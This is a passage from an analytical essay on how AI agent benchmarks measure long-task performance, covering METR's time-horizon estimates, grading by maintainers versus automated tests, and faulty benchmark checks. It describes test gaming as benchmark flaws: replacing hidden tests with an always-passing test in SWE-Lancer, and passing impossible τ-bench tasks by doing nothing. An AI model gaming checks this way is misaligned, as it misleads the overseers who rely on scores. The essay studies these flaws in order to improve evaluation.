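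A similar experiment shows how easily scoring can exaggerate the effect of length. In Luo, Zhang and colleagues' *UltraHorizon* (2025), an agent explores a grid to work out what the symbols on it do. When the number of hidden rules increased from one to five, the score of the model GLM-4.5 fell from 34.4% to 5.6%, which the paper took as evidence that length was the main problem. But the score is the share of the rules that the agent identified. Multiplying it by the number of rules gives an average of 0.34 rules identified per run when there was one to find, and 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five. The agent found almost as many rules in the longer tasks, but had to find more for a full score. *SkillHorizon* (2026), which builds long business tasks from smaller activities, likewise found that agents' progress falls behind as the requirements grow.

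Researchers also disagree about how much of the decline is due to accumulated text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that limiting how much earlier text an agent could see made its results worse, and concluded that the number of steps caused the decline. But such a limit may also remove facts the agent needs. Luo and colleagues cleared old messages but had the agent reread its own notes, which helped GLM-4.5 make better use of long runs.

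### The same subtasks, alone and within a project

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests longer and more ordinary work. The benchmark has 32 everyday projects, collected from people with varied backgrounds and adapted to a simulated world with 70 web applications. Each project consists of subtasks that depend on one another, so a later subtask may need a decision, a number or a file from an earlier one. A project can take thousands of steps. Programs and written grading criteria check the results, with an average of 195 criteria per project.

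The best model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a more capable one. No agent completed a whole project.

The second result, no completed projects out of 32, adds less than it may appear to. If each project had five subtasks and an agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each one, it would finish fewer than one project in 100 and have about a 76% chance of finishing none of the 32. The formula for perfect records also applies when every attempt fails, and by that formula, no successes in 32 projects is also compatible with a true completion rate of up to 9%.

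The most informative part of the study compares how agents did on some of the subtasks alone and inside the full projects, with exactly the same scoring criteria. Agents did substantially worse inside the full projects.

This is stronger evidence about length than a curve fitted to different tasks. The subtasks and grading stay the same, so the drop can't come from harder subtasks, a different field or stricter tests. It must come from the subtasks' place in a longer project. The drop is also more than pᴺ predicts. Under that formula, the chance of finishing everything falls with each added subtask, but the success rate on any one subtask stays the same, whereas in the projects that rate fell too.

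The comparison doesn't show why an agent fails. An agent might fail the fifth subtask because it calculated a wrong number in the second, lost track of an instruction, or gave up early. Giving the agent correct results from all the earlier subtasks, while keeping the long history in place, would help separate these explanations. If the agent then did as well as it does on the subtask alone, the likely cause would be errors carried over from earlier subtasks.

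Results from software building are more encouraging. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products through a total of 241 successive feature requests, and tested each product only when it was finished. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. There are 544 test plans, or 32 per product on average. If a model passed each one independently 98% of the time, it would pass all 32 in 52% of builds. The best result is somewhat higher, probably because failures cluster in certain builds.

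Across three releases of one family of models, the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53% on the products that Catasta made public. Under the same simple assumption, the pass rate per test plan would only have to rise from about 90% to 98% to produce this change. A benchmark that reported the share of test plans passed would therefore show a modest improvement, even though a customer would be far more likely to get a working product.

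The choice between full and partial credit affects computer-use tests in the same way. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), using six times as many tokens raised the partial score by only about 5 points, but raised the share of fully completed tasks from 13% to 20%.

### Repeating a simple operation

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tests whether a model can keep repeating a simple operation accurately. In its benchmark, LongTransduction, the model must transform every record in a long list, for example by adding up each line of numbers, sorting short lists of identifiers, looking up pairs of words or rearranging a table. This design removes poor planning, confusing websites and misunderstood requests, which can also make a long project go wrong.

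The researchers varied the total length of input and output from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 240 documents at each length. Averaged over seven open-weight models, the share of correct records fell by 62.8% in relative terms between the shortest and longest documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, but its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 55.4%. It transformed 17.1% of the longest documents without error, while four of the seven models made errors in all of them.

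Models failed partly because they lost their place. In the sorting task, they often produced a properly sorted list that didn't match the one they were supposed to sort. At the longest length, removing the record numbers cut accuracy by 64.3% on sorting and 66.4% on word lookup. The scoring accounts for some of the drop, since one skipped line in an unnumbered list can make all the following lines count as wrong.

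The rate of decline also depended heavily on the operation. On the longest documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 96.1% of the sums right but only 26.2% of the table entries, so no single half-life could describe both. Errors were also far from independent. The model produced 41 perfect documents, which would be practically impossible if they were, given its average accuracy of 55.4% and the hundreds or thousands of records in each document.

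Willette and colleagues describe the test as deliberately synthetic. It doesn't cover planning, choosing tools, interacting over several turns or recovering from errors. They also told the models not to think and turned reasoning off where possible. This probably lowered the scores, given that reasoning helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. They left out closed models because these often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. In practice, an agent would usually sort 10,000 lists by writing a short program, which wouldn't lose its place. The results are therefore more relevant to work that a program can't do, such as judging 10,000 customer complaints one by one.

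### When is it safe to extrapolate?

Extrapolating from short tasks to a long one is safest when the long one consists of many separate short tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99% of single expense claims right, and a company starts a fresh session for each of 300 similar claims. The company can expect about 297 correct results. The chance that all 300 are correct is only about 5% if the errors are independent, but that matters little if somebody can correct the few wrong ones later.

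The same prediction is much less reliable if one agent processes all the claims in a single run and the policy changes halfway through. If the agent misreads the new policy, it may get the next 150 claims wrong, and a test of single claims would not reveal this. If the final totals must also agree, one early mistake may spoil the whole job.

Checks between stages can make a task whose stages depend on each other more predictable. An agent that completes each of ten stages 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing them all. If a check catches every failure and the agent can retry each stage once, the chance rises to 90%. This assumes that the two attempts are independent and that the agent can undo a failed one.

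The required success rate matters too. If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, the half-life and Weibull models give fairly similar predictions for tasks of 30 minutes or two hours from the same suite. Their predictions differ widely for ten-hour tasks, and for which tasks the agent can complete 99% of the time. A company that needs to know about ten-hour tasks has to test tasks of that length, and one that needs 99% reliability has to run enough short tasks to measure rare failures.

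Short tests are least informative about work in which early decisions affect everything that follows and mistakes produce no visible error. Examples include planning a large software system, managing a budget for a year or running a research project. A high score on the separate parts shows that the agent has many of the necessary skills, but not that it will notice in the tenth week that a decision from the first week was wrong.

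## How far can estimates of AI time horizons be trusted?

The 50% time horizon is the best-known attempt to put short and long tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers' organisation, METR, has since published horizons for many leading models and plotted them against release dates. Many forecasts of AI progress rely on this chart, but the growth in horizons across models is much better established than the horizon of any one model.

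### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task, where an ordinary average would give two and a half hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on expert estimates.

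METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. Someone who knows the code well may need far less time, as with the requests bug. A long task must also be a single piece of work that several people could not easily split up. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

Next, an agent attempts each task, usually six to eight times. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

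METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the formula gives 50%. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks each get less weight, for the same reason that scenarios from one template add less information. Setting p to 80% gives:

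80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

So anyone who knows a model's two horizons can work out its slope. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. The ratio is 25/137, or 0.18. Therefore:

β = ln(1/4) / ln(0.18) ≈ 0.81

On GPT-5's fitted success curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. The half-life model predicts that the 80% time horizon is 0.32 times the 50% time horizon. GPT-5's ratio is lower, so its success rate falls more gradually with task length than the model predicts.

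To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

### A shortage of hard tasks

This method locates the 50% point well only if the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of it. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) objected that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of that year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31.

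The larger suite made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise, reducing the upper end of its interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated.

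The interval extends so far upwards because an agent that passes most of the tasks fails too few to show where its limit lies. If a random redraw leaves out some of the hardest tasks, the fitted curve falls very slowly and the estimated horizon becomes very long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

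A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), written for METR, Alexander Barry excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This was mainly because the exclusion removed RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time, while Opus 4.5 passed the same three in 0%, 25% and 50% of its runs.

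Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other optimisation tasks, so its RE-Bench results may well be genuine. Even so, five tasks account for most of a difference of nearly five hours.

*How to game the METR plot* warns that developers could raise their models' time horizons, perhaps unintentionally, by training them on problems similar to the benchmark's tasks, because the topic of every task is public. Comparing scores on public and private tasks can't rule this out, since developers can train models on the topics of both.

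### How the analysis changes the answer

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry then tested how much other reasonable choices would matter. These are some of the results for Opus 4.6, rounded and in some cases worked out from the percentage changes that Barry gives:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
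| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| Same slope for every model | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |

All the alternatives give a lower 50% horizon than the standard curve, although they stay within its confidence interval.

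The second row shows that the headline figure, the 50% horizon, can fall when an agent does better on short tasks. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail them. Fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell by three hours.

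Using the same slope for every model avoids some of this distortion. It also made the best predictions of any method Barry tried for task families left out of the fitting. With this method, the 80% horizon is 0.19 of the 50% horizon, close to the published ratio for GPT-5. When Opus 4.6 is fitted with its own slope, the ratio is only 0.10. The unusually large gap between its two published horizons is therefore probably due more to the curve-fitting than to the agent.

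The last row deals with errors in the human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths probably include many that METR overestimated, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

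Another error in the timings makes agents look weaker than they are. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa explains that METR leaves out attempts in which people failed, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone works on a task for eight hours without finishing it, that is evidence that the task can take more than eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

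ErnestScribbler also found that if all the timings were wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Random errors mattered much less, widening the confidence intervals by only 14%.

The largest claimed error is in the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's figures for this horizon are about ten times too long because they apply only to tasks of typical difficulty for their length. Difficult tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it.

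Barry's results make such a large error unlikely, at least for Opus 4.6. One method in Barry's comparison simply smooths the observed success rates across tasks of similar length, easy and hard alike. It gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost the same as METR's.

### Is a longer task always harder?

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 models, then fitted a flexible curve relating this difficulty to the time humans take.

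Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

On all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, the new method predicted results on unseen task families better than a version of METR's curve did. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so this criticism changes estimates of past AI progress more than the latest figures.

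Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it into human time, their estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability at these tasks well, even where its unit, human working time, is misleading.

Task length also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an agent. If METR's curve gave the correct chance of success for every run and the runs were independent, an agent would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time. In METR's data, agents did so 83% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task of that length, as GPT-5's results near its own horizon also showed.

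### How robust is the doubling time?

Many of these errors hardly affect the trend, because an error changes the trend only if it gets larger or smaller as tasks get longer. If every human timing were twice as long as it should be, for example, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

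METR may have misjudged the lengths of its longest tasks, because it estimated most of them without timing anyone. Kwa acknowledges this but points out that the tasks cover a 10,000-fold range of lengths, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks took half as long as METR assumes, the full trend would contain one doubling too many, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer.

The recent trend covers a smaller range, so the same error matters more. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or about 6.5 doublings. Removing one doubling would make the doubling time about 18% longer.

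ErnestScribbler mentions that stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that can't be tested with METR's public data. If so, METR would have underestimated how long those tasks take an average engineer, and time horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

The choice of tasks affected the trend more than anything ErnestScribbler tried. On METR's old task suite, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023, compared with every 131 days on the new one. The horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this had a much smaller effect. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 minutes with the new.

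The starting date also matters. Kwa considers the long-run slope, and the date when it would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), to be the most important numbers in the original paper. Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, was about five doublings short of that:

| Trend | Doubling time | Time from 320 minutes to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years |
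| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years |

If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were half or twice the estimate, each of these predictions would move by one doubling time, or about three to six months. Choosing a different starting year can move a prediction by a year and a half. The forecasts therefore depend more on whether recent growth continues than on the latest model's exact horizon.

Forecasts from the trend can also be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, already allowing for some acceleration. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

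### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. When METR applied its method to other fields in 2025, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at interpreting what was on the screen. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour software horizon would have a horizon of one to three minutes for visual computer use. Kwa also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

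People who defend METR's chart often cite similar growth in other fields as independent support. A critic writing in Transformer, an AI news publication, replies that the benchmarks in those fields have many of the same faults. Annotators guessed many of the task lengths, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models hard for all of these benchmarks.

Training aimed at benchmarks is the most serious concern, because it could create a trend in time horizons if companies do more of it every year and the gains don't carry over to other work. Guessed task lengths can only distort the speed of a trend, because old and new models face the same tasks.

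A time horizon means very little for some kinds of work, because the time a task takes a human only weakly predicts whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found this for questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues later found it across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa mentions a similar puzzle in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, where OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

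When the fitted curve has a shallow slope, meaning that task length hardly affects success, a slight improvement in an agent can produce a large jump on a chart of time horizons. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks at its 50% horizon rises from 50% to 55%. With GPT-5's slope of 0.81, the horizon grows by 28%. With a slope of 0.1, the same improvement makes the horizon more than seven times as long.

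### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

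Adding longer tasks helps with the shortage of tasks that the strongest models fail. But the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so human times remain uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian also warned in October that difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond the current range. Horizons could jump without much change in ability if very long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, or stall while agents continue to improve if they are much harder.

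The update also included tests of judgement, which matters for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Two tasks are too few to show how far judgement lags behind coding in general. But they test judgement, which the main suite mostly leaves out because METR designed that suite for automatic scoring. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks.

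A likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by trial and error on any task that a program can grade. Training one to choose a good research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. Kwa points out that this makes it difficult to build automatically graded tests that don't overstate real-world performance, since the tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

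### What a horizon can and can't tell a user

Agents can clearly do much longer tasks of this kind than they once could. The first GPT-4 had a confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and Opus 4.5 had one of 170 to 729 minutes, so the bottom of the later interval is about 25 times the top of the earlier one. But GPT-5's interval of 117 to 480 minutes overlaps heavily with Opus 4.5's, so the data don't support a firm ranking of those two models.

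Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. But Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Kwa also could not say whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

A company can't hand an agent every task shorter than the agent's 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are costly and hard to spot. The published 80% horizon is only a partial guide to reliability. METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so better results on long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon even if its results on short tasks are no worse.

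Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. METR's whole suite contained fewer tasks than that in January.

Doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the amount of work it can take over. A stronger agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to sort out. To estimate how much time an agent saves, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves.

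Very long horizons are even harder to interpret. One commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thinks METR may soon be able to tell whether AI makes research ten times faster, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart already far exceed those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work.

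Long time horizons are hard to interpret partly because long projects usually involve other people. Kwa asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the feedback a manager would normally give, or without any feedback. In January 2026, none of METR's tasks had an agent exchange messages with a person, so METR could not tell from its data which was true.

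## How do results change when tasks and grading become more realistic?

Suppose a company asks an agent to "sort out the March expenses" without explaining what that involves. The current policy may be in a colleague's inbox, and the shared folder contains hundreds of files unrelated to March. While the agent works, staff send corrections and argue about rejected claims. Wrong payments are hard to recover, and no program can check whether the finance director will find the result usable.

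A naturalistic task comes from real use or closely resembles it, with vague instructions, missing context, irrelevant material, changing conditions, other people, mistakes with serious consequences and a result that only a person can judge. Benchmarks built from real requests usually add several of these features at once, so a low score doesn't show which one caused it. Experiments that change one condition and keep the rest fixed are more informative, but they are rare, and most change only the grading.

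### Vaguer instructions and missing context

In an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR describes making one of its tasks messier. In the original version, an agent had to search a set of documents for a fact from "the AR report". In the new version, METR told the agent only that the answer was somewhere in a folder, replaced the folder names with random numbers, and gave the files meaningless names, such as "my_file".

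People needed 53 minutes for the new version, compared with 24 for the original. But OpenAI's o1 model succeeded in 50% of runs on the new version, compared with 34% on the original. In the original, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

The experiment used one task and one old model, with about a hundred runs in total. If METR split the runs evenly, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the improvement may be due to chance. METR also changed the instructions and the file names together, so their effects can't be separated. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever slows people down will also hurt agents.

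The best evidence on the effect of missing context comes from comparing people who know a codebase with people who don't. METR had both maintainers and outside contractors fix issues in its own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case, a maintainer produced an acceptable fix in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on one that still needed changes.

The agents, which used models from 2024, succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times. The easiest issue for maintainers, adding comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes, but the agents failed it in all of about 30 runs. The agents knew the tools better than the contractors did, but had trouble with the wider context of the project. A more direct test of the effect of context would give the same agent the same issue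 with and without a maintainer's background notes.

### METR's messiness ratings

METR also looked for the effect of realistic conditions across its longer tasks. Two contractors and a researcher rated each task on 16 yes-or-no "messiness factors", and the number of factors present became its messiness score. The factors include most of the conditions in the expenses example:

| Condition | Related messiness factors |
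|---|---|
| Vague instructions | The scoring is partly hidden; unstated requirements matter |
| Missing context | The agent must find information it couldn't know in advance |
| Irrelevant material | None |
| Changing conditions | The environment changes even if the agent does nothing |
| Other people | The task needs real-time coordination; opponents exploit mistakes |
| Costly mistakes | Mistakes are irreversible; the starting state is hard to restore; a vital resource can run out |
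| Results that need judgement | Scoring isn't fully automatic; the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer |

A task counts as allowing irreversible mistakes if a specialist at the 20th percentile of the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score during the first half of the work.

METR's tasks were not very messy. Their messiness scores averaged 3.2 and none was above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In HCAST, the largest group of rated tasks, each extra messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8.1% compared with what a task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for length.

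The paper defines this comparison once as a difference and once as a ratio, so it isn't clear whether 8.1% means percentage points or a relative change. For a task with three extra factors and a predicted success rate of 50%, the success rate would be about 26% if it means percentage points and about 38% if it means a relative change.

Messiness did not seem to slow progress. Success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, for messier and cleaner tasks alike. If this pattern also holds for much messier work, benchmarks overstate what agents can do at any given time but show their rate of improvement fairly well. METR's data can't confirm this, because they include no tasks as messy as writing a research paper.

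METR also based the ratings on factors that it expected to make tasks harder and to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness and makes the estimate less reliable for newer models. Because the factors are added together, the total doesn't show which ones matter. For example, an agent might cope well with a changing environment but badly with irreversible mistakes.

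### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Grading is easier to study by itself, because researchers can score the same work in two ways. In algorithmic scoring, a program grades the result, for example by running software tests. In holistic scoring, a person judges whether the whole result is fit for use.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two methods on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points).

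METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions, one per issue, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project, including four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, about a third of the time the issues had originally taken.

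The result is less dramatic than it sounds because it covers only four solutions. By the formula for perfect records, zero successes in four attempts is compatible with up to 53% of test-passing solutions being ready to merge. The reviewers also didn't work on the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

METR ran a much larger study the following year, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (PRs are pull requests, and "main" is the official version of the code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions to 95 issues. The solutions came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, and METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written them.

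The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To correct for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%.

After this correction, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average when graded by maintainers than by the automatic tests. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The standard error of the gap is 2.7 points, so chance can't explain it. But METR treats the 68% as exact in its calculation, although it comes from only 47 solutions and could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. An adjusted rate of 50% could therefore be anywhere from about 42% to 62%.

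The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other solutions broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. The maintainers accepted only a few more solutions from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's rejected solutions worked and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

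The tests rarely rejected acceptable solutions. Maintainers reviewed 31 solutions to 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found acceptable ones for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests in the same benchmark. Both findings can be true because a faulty test changes the result only if the agent's solution is otherwise good, and OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed.

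METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a rejected solution. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, a fault METR's staff had found in all four working solutions in the earlier study.

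### Are newer models closing the gap?

The maintainers' scores improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this finding is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn, the project with two reviewers, the maintainers' scores improved faster than the test scores.

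The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, arguing that the share of mergeable solutions stopped rising in the later part of METR's data and that models therefore made no progress in programming for over a year. A flat line fits the data slightly better than a rising one, but the data cover only five models, too few to distinguish no progress from slow progress. METR's record of rejection reasons also shows that the failures became less serious. A reply to the post points out that METR's study includes no models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it misses the jump in quality that many programmers noticed in Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

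The closest result for a newer model comes from the benchmark in Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped to write its grading criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June with 13.4% on the hardest tasks. This figure isn't comparable with METR's, because the tasks were selected for difficulty and graded against written criteria instead of a fresh judgement by a maintainer. Neither study shows how much test-passing code a maintainer would accept from later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

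### How a faulty check changes a score

Algorithmic scoring can also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for finding such faults, which covers two main conditions. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. It has outcome validity if an agent passes the check if and only if it has done the task.

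"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applied a checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity (whether solving a task requires the skill being tested), seven had problems with outcome validity (whether the grading correctly identifies success), and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The effect on scores varied widely. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, faulty checks raised scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance software work, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by replacing the hidden tests with one that always passes.

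The airline-booking tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing come from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In 38% of these tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The check looks only at whether the booking database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that never replies passes. If an agent leaves the database alone in all the impossible tasks and solves a share x of the others, its score is:

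Score = 0.38 + 0.62x

An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, because the change the customer wants is impossible. If an agent passed all of these tasks and scored 60% overall, it would have solved only about 35% of the possible tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% overall, slightly worse than doing nothing. Designers could reduce this problem by also checking whether the agent tells the customer why the change is impossible.

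Faulty checks can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, used real websites for some of its browser tasks. Its checks relied on particular page elements, so 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke when the sites changed their layouts or addresses. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points, which is the largest possible loss because 13 is 28% of 46.

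Because of problems like this, the checklist recommends freezing a benchmark's environment at release and avoiding websites that keep changing. This makes results easier to repeat, but it removes one of the conditions that make real work difficult.

### Setting the criteria without setting the answer

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the live web with 77 tasks, such as choosing a product, planning a trip or finding a flat to rent. A task can have many right answers, and these can change from day to day, so the designers decided in advance what a good answer must achieve instead of specifying the answer itself.

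In one task, the agent recommends one to three studio flats. Grading combines three kinds of check:

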